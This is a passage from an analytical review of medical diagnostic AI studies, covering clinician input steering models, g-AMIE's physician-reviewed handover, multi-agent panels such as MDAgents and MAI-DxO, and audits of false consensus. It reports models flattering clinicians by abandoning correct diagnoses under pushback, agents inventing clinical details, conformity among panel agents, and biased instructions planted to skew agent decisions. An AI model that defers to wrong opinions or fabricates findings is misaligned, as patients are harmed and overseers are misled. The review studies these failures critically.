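The most useful finding for designing a handover is that the AI's diagnoses matched the physician's far more often when it received the physician's answers with the case. The AI in the AI-second arm had instructions to analyse the case before considering those answers, but they were in the same message. In a follow-up analysis of 29 cases from each arm, drawn from two of the six vignettes, Everett and colleagues checked whether the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when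 the AI had received the physician's answers, but in only 3% when it had not. On these numbers, 13 of every 14 complete matches came from exposure to the physician's answers, although a physician would naturally read the matches as confirmation.

Software can keep the physician's answers from influencing the AI by first sending the case without them, storing the AI's response, and only then adding them. Leaving the answers out is more reliable than telling a model to ignore them.

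### How far a clinician's opinion moves a model

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured the same effect on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each configuration answered every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

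1. The model received only the case.
2. It also received an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one, and the expert's next steps.
3. It received the same list without the right diagnosis, and next steps that an inexperienced physician might propose, most of them potentially harmful.

When the model received a clinician's list, it also had instructions to do its own analysis and not mimic the clinician. The expert's list raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and the flawed list lowered it by 5.4.

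These averages do not show that clinicians' opinions do more good than harm. A model that merely copied the expert's list would have included the right diagnosis automatically. The flawed list was also a mild test, because it left out the right diagnosis without arguing for a wrong one. The averages hide large differences between models as well:

| Model | Change in right diagnoses after the flawed list (percentage points) | Potentially fatal steps repeated at least once |
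|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 | 77.8% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | −10.4 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | +0.2 | 11.1% |

The last column counts a step if the model recommended it in any of the 20 runs, even if it might have proposed the step anyway. The percentages are consistent with a total of 27 steps, so each step accounts for almost four percentage points.

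In another experiment, the model chose a diagnosis and a simulated clinician then argued for a different one. GPT-4o gave up a right diagnosis for a plausible wrong one 97% of the time, and a wrong diagnosis for the right one 100% of the time. Its agreement after such an argument is therefore almost no evidence that the clinician is right. GPT-5 with reasoning turned on gave up a right diagnosis only about 6% to 7% of the time, but it accepted a correction in only about 27% of the cases it had got wrong. A physician discussing a case with such a model will find its errors hard to correct.

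Adding reasons to the clinician's opinion had opposite effects on different models. GPT-5, run without reasoning, accepted a wrong diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the clinician gave supporting reasons and 16.5% when the clinician only stated the diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it 42.9% of the time with reasons and 73.9% without. With no general rule, a hospital would have to test the model it uses.

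Lopez and colleagues found several ways to reduce the steering:

- **Stating uncertainty.** They put a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's list. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the accuracy that the flawed list had cost them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose slightly above its unaided score. All three kept the benefit of a good list. Telling the model that the clinician was inexperienced had a similar effect.
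- **Filtering by majority.** They kept only the next steps that a model recommended in more than half of its 20 runs. This cut the average share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also removed 20.5% of the expert's helpful steps.
- **More reasoning.** This made GPT-5 and Qwen3 more resistant to the flawed list, but had no consistent effect on the Claude Sonnet or Gemini 3 Pro models.
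- **Asking the model first.** Lopez and colleagues recommend this for models that conform easily. It is also the only one of the four that removes the clinician's influence from the first answer altogether.

The result on uncertainty supports honest reporting of doubt less than it appears to. The same sentence preceded both good and bad lists, so it was only a general disclaimer, and nobody tested a specific doubt, such as a blood result that does not fit. The prompts were also unreliable for potentially fatal steps. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of these steps without the prompts and between 37.0% and 51.9% with them.

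Newer models have replaced most of those tested, and a clinician's opinion may sway them less. A hospital can check this by running its own past cases through a newer model, with and without a clinician's opinion attached.

### Guardrailed AMIE: a handover for approval

Google's guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, hands the case over in the other direction, from an AI to a physician. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, built it on the Gemini 2.0 Flash model. It works in four steps:

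1. One agent interviews the patient by text. It forms a provisional differential and asks questions to narrow it down, without telling the patient what it suspects.
2. Another agent checks each message before the patient sees it, and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient.
3. A third agent writes a note in the standard SOAP format: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (findings and test results), assessment and plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
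4. A primary care physician reads the note beside the full transcript, edits it, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The physician can review the case at any time after the interview and does not have to supervise it live. But the ban on individual advice covers tests and referrals, so a service of this kind would need a separate rule for emergencies that cannot wait for the review.

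Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career primary care physicians interviewed the same actors under the same restriction. More experienced physicians reviewed all the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
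| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the patient message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

The comparison favours the AI because physicians normally discuss possible diagnoses with patients, and those in the study had no training in withholding them. Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the results as a measure of how clinicians perform in practice.

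Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full consultation by text, so one physician could handle roughly 1.7 times as many patients. This is a rough estimate because the consultation times came from an earlier experiment. g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians' and took slightly longer to review, and the reviewers who gave interviews said reading and editing them took significant effort. Across all groups, reviewers thought about 40% of note sections needed a clinically significant edit.

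It is unclear how much the patients would have gained from this effort. Independent raters judged that the reviewers' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. They also judged that reviewers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios. Vedadi and colleagues point out that the reviewers had no specific training for the task and few ways to escalate a case or contact the patient. Reviewers may also have edited for purposes the ratings did not measure, such as billing.

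Reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up or got wrong, which is a good reason to include the transcript. In one case, g-AMIE left the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of the note and then rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely, a mistake nobody could have caught from the note alone.

The reviewers could always see g-AMIE's assessment and plan, so the study cannot show what they would have concluded on their own. The SOAP format would make this easy to test, because the software could hide those sections until the physician had written a diagnosis. Writing the diagnosis first would probably use up some of the time saved.

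### The same question written two ways

Suppose the team treating the Boston patient, who they thought had failing medication but who really had heart inflammation from lupus, had asked a consultant for advice. The two handovers below are invented, as are their other clinical details. This one steers the consultant:

> Patient with a pulmonary embolism, getting worse on blood thinners. This looks like treatment failure. Do you agree that we should switch drugs?

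This one does not:

> The patient was admitted six days ago with a pulmonary embolism and improved on blood thinners until day four, when chest pain and breathlessness returned. They have missed no doses. They have a history of lupus. The pain is worse when they lie flat, which we cannot explain. We have not yet repeated the scan. The history, examination and test results are attached. What could explain the change, and what should we check first?

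In the steering version, the team asks for agreement and, worse, leaves out lupus because it has no bearing on whether a blood thinner is working. A consultant with only that message could reject the team's theory and still have little reason to think of the heart. The neutral version includes the history and the finding that does not fit, but leaves out the theory. The team can write its theory down separately and send it after the consultant has answered, so the consultant can still criticise it.

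## Running a panel of machines and comparing it with one model

In a machine panel, one agent, the chair, closes the discussion and gives the final answer. Often all the agents run on the same model, so a "radiologist", a "surgeon" and a "pathologist" are one model writing in three roles. Such a panel may do no better than asking that model the same question several times.

### MDAgents, step by step

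Kim, Park and colleagues (2024), in *MDAgents*, built a system that sets up a panel only for cases that seem to need one. It works in four steps:

1. A moderator agent, with instructions to act as a general practitioner, rates the complexity of the case as low, moderate or high. This is where the system decides whether to consult at all.
2. A recruiter agent picks the members: one generalist for a low rating, a team of specialists for a moderate one, and a series of teams for a high one.
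3. The members discuss the case. With one generalist there is no discussion. A team of specialists exchanges messages over several rounds until the members agree or reach a limit, and the moderator gives each of them feedback when they disagree. In a series of teams, each team writes a report for the next one.
4. A decision-making agent reads the single answer, the conversation or the reports, and gives the final answer.

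The moderator bases its first decision on how complicated the question looks, before any agent has tried to answer it. Under the expected-loss rule, the decision would depend instead on whether a team is likely to correct the answer that one agent would give. A case of a rare disease that resembles a common one may look simple and go to a single agent, whose answer nobody checks. A long question about several chronic illnesses may go to a series of teams, although one agent would have answered it correctly.

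In one example, five AI agents were asked what a picture of a sliced myelolipoma, a benign tumour, showed. The agents acting as pathologist, radiologist and endocrinologist chose fibrosis (scar tissue), while those acting as surgeon and oncologist chose haemorrhage. The moderator chose haemorrhage, on the grounds that bleeding is a known complication of these tumours. A moderator that can overrule the majority can correct its mistakes, but can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

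MDAgents had the best accuracy on seven of ten sets of medical questions, beating the best earlier method by up to 4.2%. It ran on GPT-4 for nine of the ten sets, and most questions included all the information needed to answer them.

The size of that gain depends a lot on which version of the single model the panel is compared with. On the MedQA exam questions, GPT-4 without a panel scored 75.0% when it answered directly and 82.5% when it had examples and reasoned step by step. When it reasoned this way several times and software took the most common answer, it scored 83.9%, so it gained almost nine points over direct answers without any discussion. On another set, PubMedQA, switching from direct answers to this repeated method lowered the score from 61.5% to 58.7%. Kim, Park and colleagues deserve some credit for including repeated answers among their comparisons.

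They also report that the moderator's feedback and outside medical knowledge together raised the accuracy of group discussions by an average of 11.8%. A single model can also look up medical knowledge, so this figure does not show how much the discussion itself contributed.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose five agents each speak twice and a chair then decides, which takes 11 calls to the model. The model in the earlier example is right on 80% of cases overall but always makes the same mistake on some of them. A majority vote over 11 runs would raise its accuracy to 84.7%. A panel that scored 84% would therefore be four points better than a single run but slightly worse than the vote, which uses the same number of calls.

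To find out what the discussion adds, a researcher has to keep several things equal:

- Both sides use the same underlying model. If the panel mixes models, its opponent should be the best member working alone.
- Both sides have the same information, including reference works and the right to order tests.
- Both sides use the same number of calls. The single model spends its calls on repeated answers, which software then combines. Counting tokens is stricter, because agents in later rounds have to read everything that came before.
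- Both sides have equally good instructions, and the developers write them using cases that are not in the test.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Developers may spend months on a panel's prompts and then compare the panel with a single model that has only a few lines of instructions.

A hospital choosing what to buy can run the panel on any model it likes, so it should compare the panel with the best single model available for the same money.

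### How MAI-DxO works

The best-known machine panel is the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Unlike the exam questions above, each case begins with two or three sentences, and the diagnostician has to ask for everything else.

A second model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and reveals only what the diagnostician specifically requests. If the published case does not report a test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses and flagged eight as potentially problematic. A third model then grades the final diagnosis against the published one. Each physician visit costs $300, and test prices come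 from a large American health system.

One language model plays all five members of the panel:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser proposes up to three tests per round that would best tell these diagnoses apart.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could refute it.
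- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper alternatives and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After debating, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, gives a diagnosis. In the version with a budget, a separate call to the model tracks spending and estimates the price of each order. The panel can cancel a test once it has the price.

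In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In its first round, the panel, also running on o3, considered toxins available in the hospital. It asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything, the patient confirmed drinking it, and the panel reached the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795.

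### MAI-DxO against the same model alone

The table gives the 2025 results for o3 on all 304 cases.

| Set-up | Correct diagnoses | Visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels, with a final panel choosing the diagnosis | 85.5% | $7,184 |

A single panel without a budget was 3.3 percentage points more accurate than o3 alone, a difference of ten cases out of 304 that was not statistically significant. The reduction in cost was significant, as was the gain in accuracy from combining several panels.

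Nori and colleagues used the same model and gatekeeper for the panel and for o3 alone. They also kept the 56 most recent cases hidden until they had finished designing the panel, and its advantage was similar on those. But the instructions differed greatly. The prompt for o3 alone was a few lines long, did not mention money, and told the model to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis. Much of the saving might come from telling the model that tests are expensive, which doesn't require five roles. Testing a single o3 with the same instructions about cost and a running total of its spending would settle this.

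The combination of several panels should also be compared with its equivalent, which is several runs of o3 followed by a final step to choose the best diagnosis. Nori and colleagues compared it with only one run. Each extra run can order its own tests, so a fair comparison would give both sides the same amount to spend on tests. The number of model calls matters less here because the calls cost only about 15 cents per case.

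The grader was also o3, which could be a problem because Goel and colleagues found that models tend to favour answers from similar models. This probably had little effect here, because the grader was given the correct diagnosis. Physicians regraded 56 of the panel's diagnoses and 56 of the human physicians' diagnoses. They disagreed with the grader on five, and thought it had been too strict on four of them.

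### The 2026 results and the physicians

*Science* published the peer-reviewed version on 22 October 2026. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the 304 complex cases correctly and 80% of 325 emergency cases, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). The generalist physicians scored 36% and 47%.

These physicians worked without colleagues. In the 2025 version, they also had no reference works or search engines, and 21 generalists correctly diagnosed an average of 19.9% of the 56 newest cases. Mediafax's *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas* reports that in the *Science* version, physicians scored about 22% without textbooks and online resources and 36% with them.

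A generalist with a patient like this would normally phone a specialist, but nobody measured how much that call would have helped. Comparing a panel with a lone physician has the same weakness as comparing it with a single answer from a model. Barnett and colleagues found that merging the diagnosis lists of even two physicians improved accuracy, so a group of physicians with references would be a better comparison. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether systems like theirs should be compared with individual physicians or whole hospital teams.

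The new version also tested more recent models. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports their results on the complex cases with and without the panel.

| Model | Alone | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | Almost 69% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | About 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | Almost 87% |

The panel also reduced the cost per case from about $8,400 to about $5,400 with GPT-5, but the cost fell only slightly with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026.

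The 15-point gain for GPT-5.5 may be weaker evidence than it appears that panels still help the newest models. GPT-5.5 alone did seven points worse than the older GPT-5 alone, which is strange for a more capable model. Perhaps the short prompt suits it badly, for example by letting it commit to a diagnosis too early. If so, part of the gain came from making up for a poor prompt, and a better prompt might have achieved the same without a panel.

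The panel made no clear difference on the emergency cases. It improved neither accuracy nor cost for GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 scored about 85% at a similar cost with or without it. The 80% in the headlines appears to come from the panel running on GPT-5. If so, using GPT-5.5 without the panel would have been the better choice for these patients.

The choice of model mattered more than the panel on the complex cases as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained over 20 points from the panel but still scored about ten points below GPT-5 without a panel. The 2025 results had the same pattern, with the panel raising accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies and weaker models gaining the most.

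### Good parts that make a bad system

In some multi-agent systems, the agents divide up the work and never discuss it. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) studied this design in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, using the records of 2,400 patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. All had come to the emergency department with abdominal pain and had one of four diseases, including appendicitis. One agent ordered tests, a second marked the lab results as high, normal or low, and a third produced a ranked list of diagnoses.

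Bedi and colleagues tried eight models on half the cases, with each model doing all three jobs. They then built a "best of breed" system from the best model for each job: GPT-4o to order the tests, GPT-4.1 to read the lab results, and Gemini 2.0 Flash to make the diagnosis. On the other half of the cases, this system got 67.7% right, while one of the best multi-agent systems without such selection got 77.4%, a difference of about 115 of 1,190 patients.

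The fall is surprising because Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 78.0% on the first half when it did all the work itself. Its score dropped about ten points when it had to diagnose from tests another model had chosen. Bedi and colleagues attribute the result to the flow of information and poor compatibility between the agents.

The way they chose the winners may also have contributed. GPT-4o won the first job because it covered the most categories of recommended tests per test ordered. This measure rewards short orders, and across all the systems it had almost no relation to diagnostic accuracy. Gemini may have needed a test that GPT-4o had not ordered, and it had no way to request it. A specialist has the same problem when the referring physician sends only the facts that seemed relevant.

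The 26 multi-agent systems were better than the eight single models at ordering tests efficiently and reading lab results, but hardly any better at diagnosis. A randomly chosen multi-agent system would diagnose more accurately than a randomly chosen single model 52.9% of the time. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and the agents worked in a fixed sequence, so these results are weak evidence about panels that discuss a case. They are still a good reason to test a whole system's diagnoses of patients before trusting the scores of its parts.

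*When Teamwork Fails*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), studies a different task, using several types of data to predict which intensive care patients will die in hospital. It finds that established multi-agent designs become disproportionately sensitive to small changes in the input as they get more complex. The systems had no training or worked examples for the task, so a system with either might be less sensitive.

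A plausible reason is that each agent works from the previous one's text, so an early change in wording can grow from one agent to the next. If a patient's estimated risk of death changes because someone listed the lab results in another order, a physician cannot use it to decide who needs attention first. Before buying a panel, a hospital could test for this by changing irrelevant details in old records and comparing how much the estimates change for the panel and for a single model.

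### The pooled evidence

*The Application Landscape Analysis of Multi-agent Collaboration Research in the Medical Field*, a 2026 preprint by Zhu, Li and colleagues, includes a meta-analysis of eight studies that compared multi-agent systems with single models. In the supplement, they also assess how fair each comparison was, which matters more than the average gain.

| Condition | Met | Not met | Not reported |
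|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model and settings | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Same number of tokens allowed | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Same access to tools and outside sources | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Full prompts published | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Prompts developed on separate cases | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Only two of the eight studies met all of the first three conditions, and both tested medical knowledge with exam-style questions. An average over these studies therefore cannot show how much discussion adds when physicians or models diagnose patients.

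Zhu and colleagues separately list five comparisons on diagnosis. All five favour the multi-agent system, but in most of them it had some other advantage. Two of the results are F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are right.

| Diagnostic task | Cases | Single model | Multi-agent system | Other advantage of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases (MAC) | 302 | 19.7% | 34.1% | None listed |
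| Liver diseases (MAGIC) | 3,441 | 68.6% (F1) | 81.4% (F1) | A medical knowledge base and guideline checks |
| Bowel obstruction | 234 | 87.2% | 94.4% | Different models from the single one |
| Digestive diseases (DeepGut) | 20 | 52.9% | 97.8% | More types of data |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1,362 | 78% (F1) | 88% (F1) | More types of data |

The DeepGut figures show that some of these results are weak evidence. An accuracy of 97.8% isn't possible on 20 cases with one diagnosis each, since 19 correct would be 95% and 20 would be 100%, so the study must have counted something other than patients. Zhu and colleagues' comparison also leaves out DILIConsult, a system for drug-induced liver injury whose results on 22 cases did not differ significantly from those of the alternatives.

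The result for MAC (Multi-Agent Conversation) is the most persuasive. Three "doctor" agents and a supervisor, all running on GPT-4, discussed published cases of rare diseases. They ranked the right disease first in over 40 more cases than GPT-4 alone, a gain of 14 percentage points. One would also expect discussion to help with rare diseases, because a single model tends to stop at the common disease that fits most of the findings. But GPT-4 is several generations old, and the gain may be smaller for a stronger model that already suggests rare diseases unprompted.

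One study in the review, by Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026), directly compared ways of combining models, although its task was sorting research abstracts. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary, a simple vote among different models did better than a debate or a stronger model acting as judge, and it cost less than a fourteenth as much as the judge. Debate helped the weakest model most, but it made the models' opinions more alike, which removes part of the reason for consulting several.

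### Where a panel has earned its cost

The best evidence for panels comes from difficult, unexplained illnesses where someone still has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. For these cases, a panel adds cents to the bill and, in simulations, can save thousands of dollars in tests. One well-instructed model might achieve most of those savings, but a hospital that finds a panel easier to set up than a good prompt loses little by using one.

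Paying for the last few points of accuracy is harder to justify. In the 2025 results, going from the panel with a budget to several combined panels added 5.6 percentage points to accuracy and about $4,800 to the cost of each case, or roughly $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. This could be worth it for a patient with a treatable disease that nobody has identified, but probably not for every patient with a cough.

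When the patient's record is complete and only the diagnosis is missing, repeated answers from the best available model are a better starting point than a panel. They take few resources to produce, and a panel is worth using only if it helps more than they do. Disagreement among them can also signal when to consult someone else. The same applies to emergency cases like those in the *Science* paper, where a panel changed almost nothing. Current evidence is against using panels for risk scores in intensive care.

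The agent that makes the diagnosis should be able to order tests itself, or at least send questions back. A panel of different models makes more sense in principle than one model in several roles, but the gain may still be small, as it was when Zöller and colleagues combined five models.

All of this evidence comes from patients who were ill. Nori and colleagues point out that none of their 304 cases involved a healthy person or a harmless condition, so they could not measure false alarms. An agent assigned to challenge the obvious diagnosis is useful when that diagnosis is wrong. In an ordinary clinic the obvious diagnosis is usually right, and the agent might send healthy people for tests they don't need.

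## How machines come to agree on a wrong diagnosis

When all the agents on a machine panel reach the same diagnosis, their agreement is good evidence only if they checked the case separately. False consensus is agreement that comes from shared errors or from the discussion itself, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes both causes. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes even before the discussion starts. Agents also conform during the discussion, because developers train language models to be agreeable, and so they drift towards whatever diagnosis the others seem to support.

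The final answer does not reveal whether either of these happened. To find out, someone has to read the discussion.

### An audit of 14,400 discussions

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, did this for six panel designs. They call their method MedAgentAudit, and they revised the study in 2026. It has four steps:

1. They ran the six designs on exam-style medical questions and kept 3,600 logs, which record everything the agents wrote.
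2. GPT-5.2 read 720 of these logs alongside the correct answers and listed what had gone wrong in each. Two clinical experts merged its labels into ten types of failure.
3. Clinical experts annotated another 360 logs and found no failure that the list had missed.
4. An auditor agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, looked for the ten failures at fixed points in 14,400 new discussions. It took no part in them.

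The list of failures comes from 720 logs, which a language model read first. The 14,400 discussions cover only 600 different questions, because each question went through all six designs with four models. Half of the questions are text only, and half include a radiology or pathology image.

In three of the designs (ColaCare, MedAgents and MAC), several agents analyse the case, a chair sums up their views, and the agents can then review the result or discuss it further. In MDAgents and HealthcareAgent, the chair's ruling ends the process. ReConcile has no chair and takes a weighted vote. Overall, discussion did little to improve accuracy. The designs' results work out at 70.2% to 74.3% correct, compared with 73.7% for the same models answering alone.

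The table gives the share of cases in which the auditor flagged each failure at least once. Some rates cover only the designs or cases in which the failure could occur. Zhu, Gu and colleagues checked the auditor by drawing 20 flags at random for each failure and having three clinical experts judge each flag. The last column shows how many flags a majority of the experts confirmed.

| Stage | Failure | Cases | Flags confirmed |
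|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | An agent reports something the text or image does not support | 16.63% | 13 of 20 |
| Reading the case | An agent ignores the image or avoids the question | 4.59% | 17 of 20 |
| Discussion | The panel lacks the right specialist | 22.71% | 19 of 20 |
| Discussion | A "specialist" gives only generic reasoning | 42.73% | 12 of 20 |
| Discussion | An agent repeats initial views | 98.42% | 17 of 20 |
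| Discussion | Agents leave a factual conflict unresolved | 9.33% | 14 of 20 |
| Decision | The chair relies on an agent's role instead of evidence | 28.76% | 13 of 20 |
| Decision | The chair changes its answer between rounds without new information | 18.53% | 16 of 20 |
| Decision | The chair overlooks contradictory reasons for the same answer | 5.48% | 17 of 20 |
| Decision | A wrong majority suppresses a correct minority | 5.11% | 14 of 20 |

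The experts judged 200 moments that the auditor had flagged and 200 that it had not. They found that 48 of the flags, or 24%, were false positives, and that the auditor had missed only six failures among the unflagged moments.

Most of the rates are therefore probably too high. If 13 of every 20 flags for relying on a role are right, the rate falls from 28.76% to about 19%, or somewhat more because a case counts if any one of its flags is right. The rate of unsupported observations is harder to correct, because the experts found two among the 20 moments that the auditor had passed. The auditor passed the great majority of readings, so it could be missing as many errors as it wrongly reports.

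The auditor, Gemini 3 Flash, was also one of the models under audit. If it misreads a scan as a panel member, it may misread the scan the same way as the auditor and miss the error. It flagged 3.6% of its own first readings of images, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.2 and 40.2% for Qwen-3VL, a small open model. Gemini may well be good at reading images, but its figure is the least reliable of the three.

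### From a misreading to a unanimous answer

One of the audited cases, a question about a pathology image, went wrong as follows:

1. An agent chose option A, which was correct. In its explanation, however, it mistook the specimen's label for a "surgical clamp" and described the picture as a "surgical exposure", as if it showed an operation.
2. The discussion took up this description and elaborated on it.
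3. The panel agreed unanimously on option B, which was wrong.

Anyone checking only the first agent's answer would have found nothing to correct. The false description of the image misled later agents, which tended to respond to what earlier agents had written instead of the image itself. Zhu, Gu and colleagues recommend rerunning such a case with the facts corrected, because further discussion would still rest on the false description.

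Misreadings of this kind occur mostly with images. The auditor flagged between 15% and 23% of first readings on the three sets of image questions, compared with 2% to 4% on the three sets of text questions.

The next stage, discussion, could in principle catch these errors. The 98.42% figure for repeated views may overstate how often it fails to, because it counts a case if even one agent repeats itself once. The rate per audited contribution is lower, at 86.89%. Repetition is also harmless when the first answer is right, because a reviewer then has little to add. In the first round of reviews, repetition was most common on MedQA, the licensing-exam questions, where the panels were right about 89% of the time. The rate shows that a later agent's agreement is weak evidence, but it doesn't show that repetition causes wrong answers.

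Two of the logs show the difference between repetition and review. In one, agents had to judge a study that compared ultrasound guidance with guidance by anatomical landmarks. Ultrasound helped only a subgroup of 52 patients, while the other 188 did equally well with either method, so the correct answer was "maybe". The reviewing agent kept repeating the result for the subgroup. In the other log, about a study of inserting breathing tubes in a helicopter, the reviewer gave the panel something to reconsider by pointing out that 30 attempts were too few to dismiss two tubes that had gone into the oesophagus.

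When the agents still disagree, the chair has to choose, often without going back to the evidence. In one case, it followed the agent labelled "Radiology" on a pelvic scan, although two other specialists disagreed. In another, the radiology agent correctly identified enlarged ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces in the brain), but the chair followed two agents that had classified them as normal. Trusting the radiologist more would have helped in the second case, but doing so as a general rule would be another case of authority bias, because the "radiologist" on such a panel is usually the same model as the other agents.

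The 5.11% rate for suppressing a correct minority is a share of all audited cases, including those in which every agent agreed and there was no minority to suppress. The rate must be higher among cases that had a correct minority, but Zhu, Gu and colleagues do not give that figure.

Agents can also agree on an answer without agreeing on the reasons for it. In one case, three specialists all chose option E but used incompatible rules for staging a cancer from the lymph nodes. The chair described the conflicting rules as differences in terminology, and a vote count would have shown only that the choice was unanimous.

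Zhu, Gu and colleagues report that authority bias becomes more common as a discussion goes on, appearing in 35.30% of the chair's first syntheses, 63.23% of its second and 68.75% of its third. But the later rates come from far fewer syntheses, with 310 in the second round and 96 in the third, compared with 4,802 in the first. Panels that reach a third round are mostly those that could not agree earlier, so they have the hardest cases. This selection could explain some or all of the rise, and following the same cases from round to round would show how much.

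### When the agent who asks is biased

Agents in a panel usually start from the same record, whereas a specialist in an ordinary consultation hears about the patient from whoever requests the consultation. A bias in that first account can affect everything after it.

*Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases in Multi-Agent Medical Systems for Clinical Diagnoses* (Hassan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with GPT-4.1. A "doctor" agent interviewed a "patient", ordered tests, picked a type of specialist, and could discuss the case with that specialist for up to five turns before giving a diagnosis. In each of 33 experimental conditions, the researchers added one bias to the agents' instructions, mainly the doctor's. In one, they told the doctor about a recent case in which similar symptoms had turned out to be cancer.

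Although the doctor could consult a specialist, biasing instructions still lowered its accuracy. On the MedQA cases, it was right 80% of the time without a biasing instruction and 48% of the time with one that encouraged premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis too early. On cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, accuracy fell from 52% to as low as 24%, when the instruction encouraged the doctor to follow the majority.

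It is less clear what happened in the consultations, because Hassan and colleagues report no results for the specialists' own diagnoses. The specialists may have adopted the doctor's theory, much as the models Lopez and colleagues tested did with a clinician's list. In that case, the remedy is to give the specialist the facts without the doctor's opinion. Or the specialists may have objected and the doctor ignored them. Hiding the opinion would then change little, and someone other than the doctor should make the final decision.

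The samples are also small, with 25 cases per condition and dataset, so the fall from 80% to 48% is a difference of eight cases. All 33 biases lowered accuracy on both datasets, but each dataset has only one baseline. A score of 20 out of 25 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 61% to 91%, and if the baseline score was high by chance, every bias would look harmful. Hassan and colleagues also tried some of the biases on other models, where the effects were inconsistent and a biased doctor sometimes did better.

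Deliberate tampering could exploit the same weakness, because manipulated agents can outvote a sound one.

### What the chair's instructions decide

Because the chair has the last word, its instructions could matter more than anything the other agents write. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with a simulated spine surgery department of seven agents, most running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agents discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord.

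The agents who presented each case and assessed its risks did so once, and the program replayed their statements word for word in every run. Every chair therefore started from the same evidence. Only the instructions for the chair and its deputy changed:

- The neutral chair could run the meeting as it saw fit.
- The consultative chair had to ask at least two junior colleagues for their opinions and revise its plan when an objection had merit.
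- The autocratic chair had to rule quickly and reject objections.
- The avoidant chair had to magnify risks, look for more evidence and shift the decision onto the family where it could.

Each chair ruled on each case three times, for 60 runs per chair. The neutral chair chose to operate immediately in 57% of its runs, the consultative chair in 52%, the autocratic chair in 93% and the avoidant chair in 2%. In nearly all the other runs, the chair ordered more tests first. Every chair planned surgery, immediately or later, in at least 88% of its runs, so the instructions mostly changed when to operate.

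The 93% is less surprising given that the chair was told to rule quickly. But Bai and colleagues also wrote a version that described only the chair's personality, without mentioning surgery, tests or the family. In that version, an autocratic chair whose self-esteem depended on being right chose to operate immediately in 77.5% of runs, compared with 15% for an anxious, avoidant chair. Large effects in the same direction also appeared in smaller tests with another model and with reworded instructions.

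The experiment can't separate the chair's effect from the deputy's, because both sets of instructions changed together. For example, the deputy facing the autocratic chair had instructions to soften its disagreement. The experiment also can't show which chair was right, because the published treatment was only one team's choice. Still, a hospital that buys a panel may never see the few lines of instructions that move its decisions from 2% to 93%. It should ask for them and test what happens when they change.

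### Agreement corrected for chance

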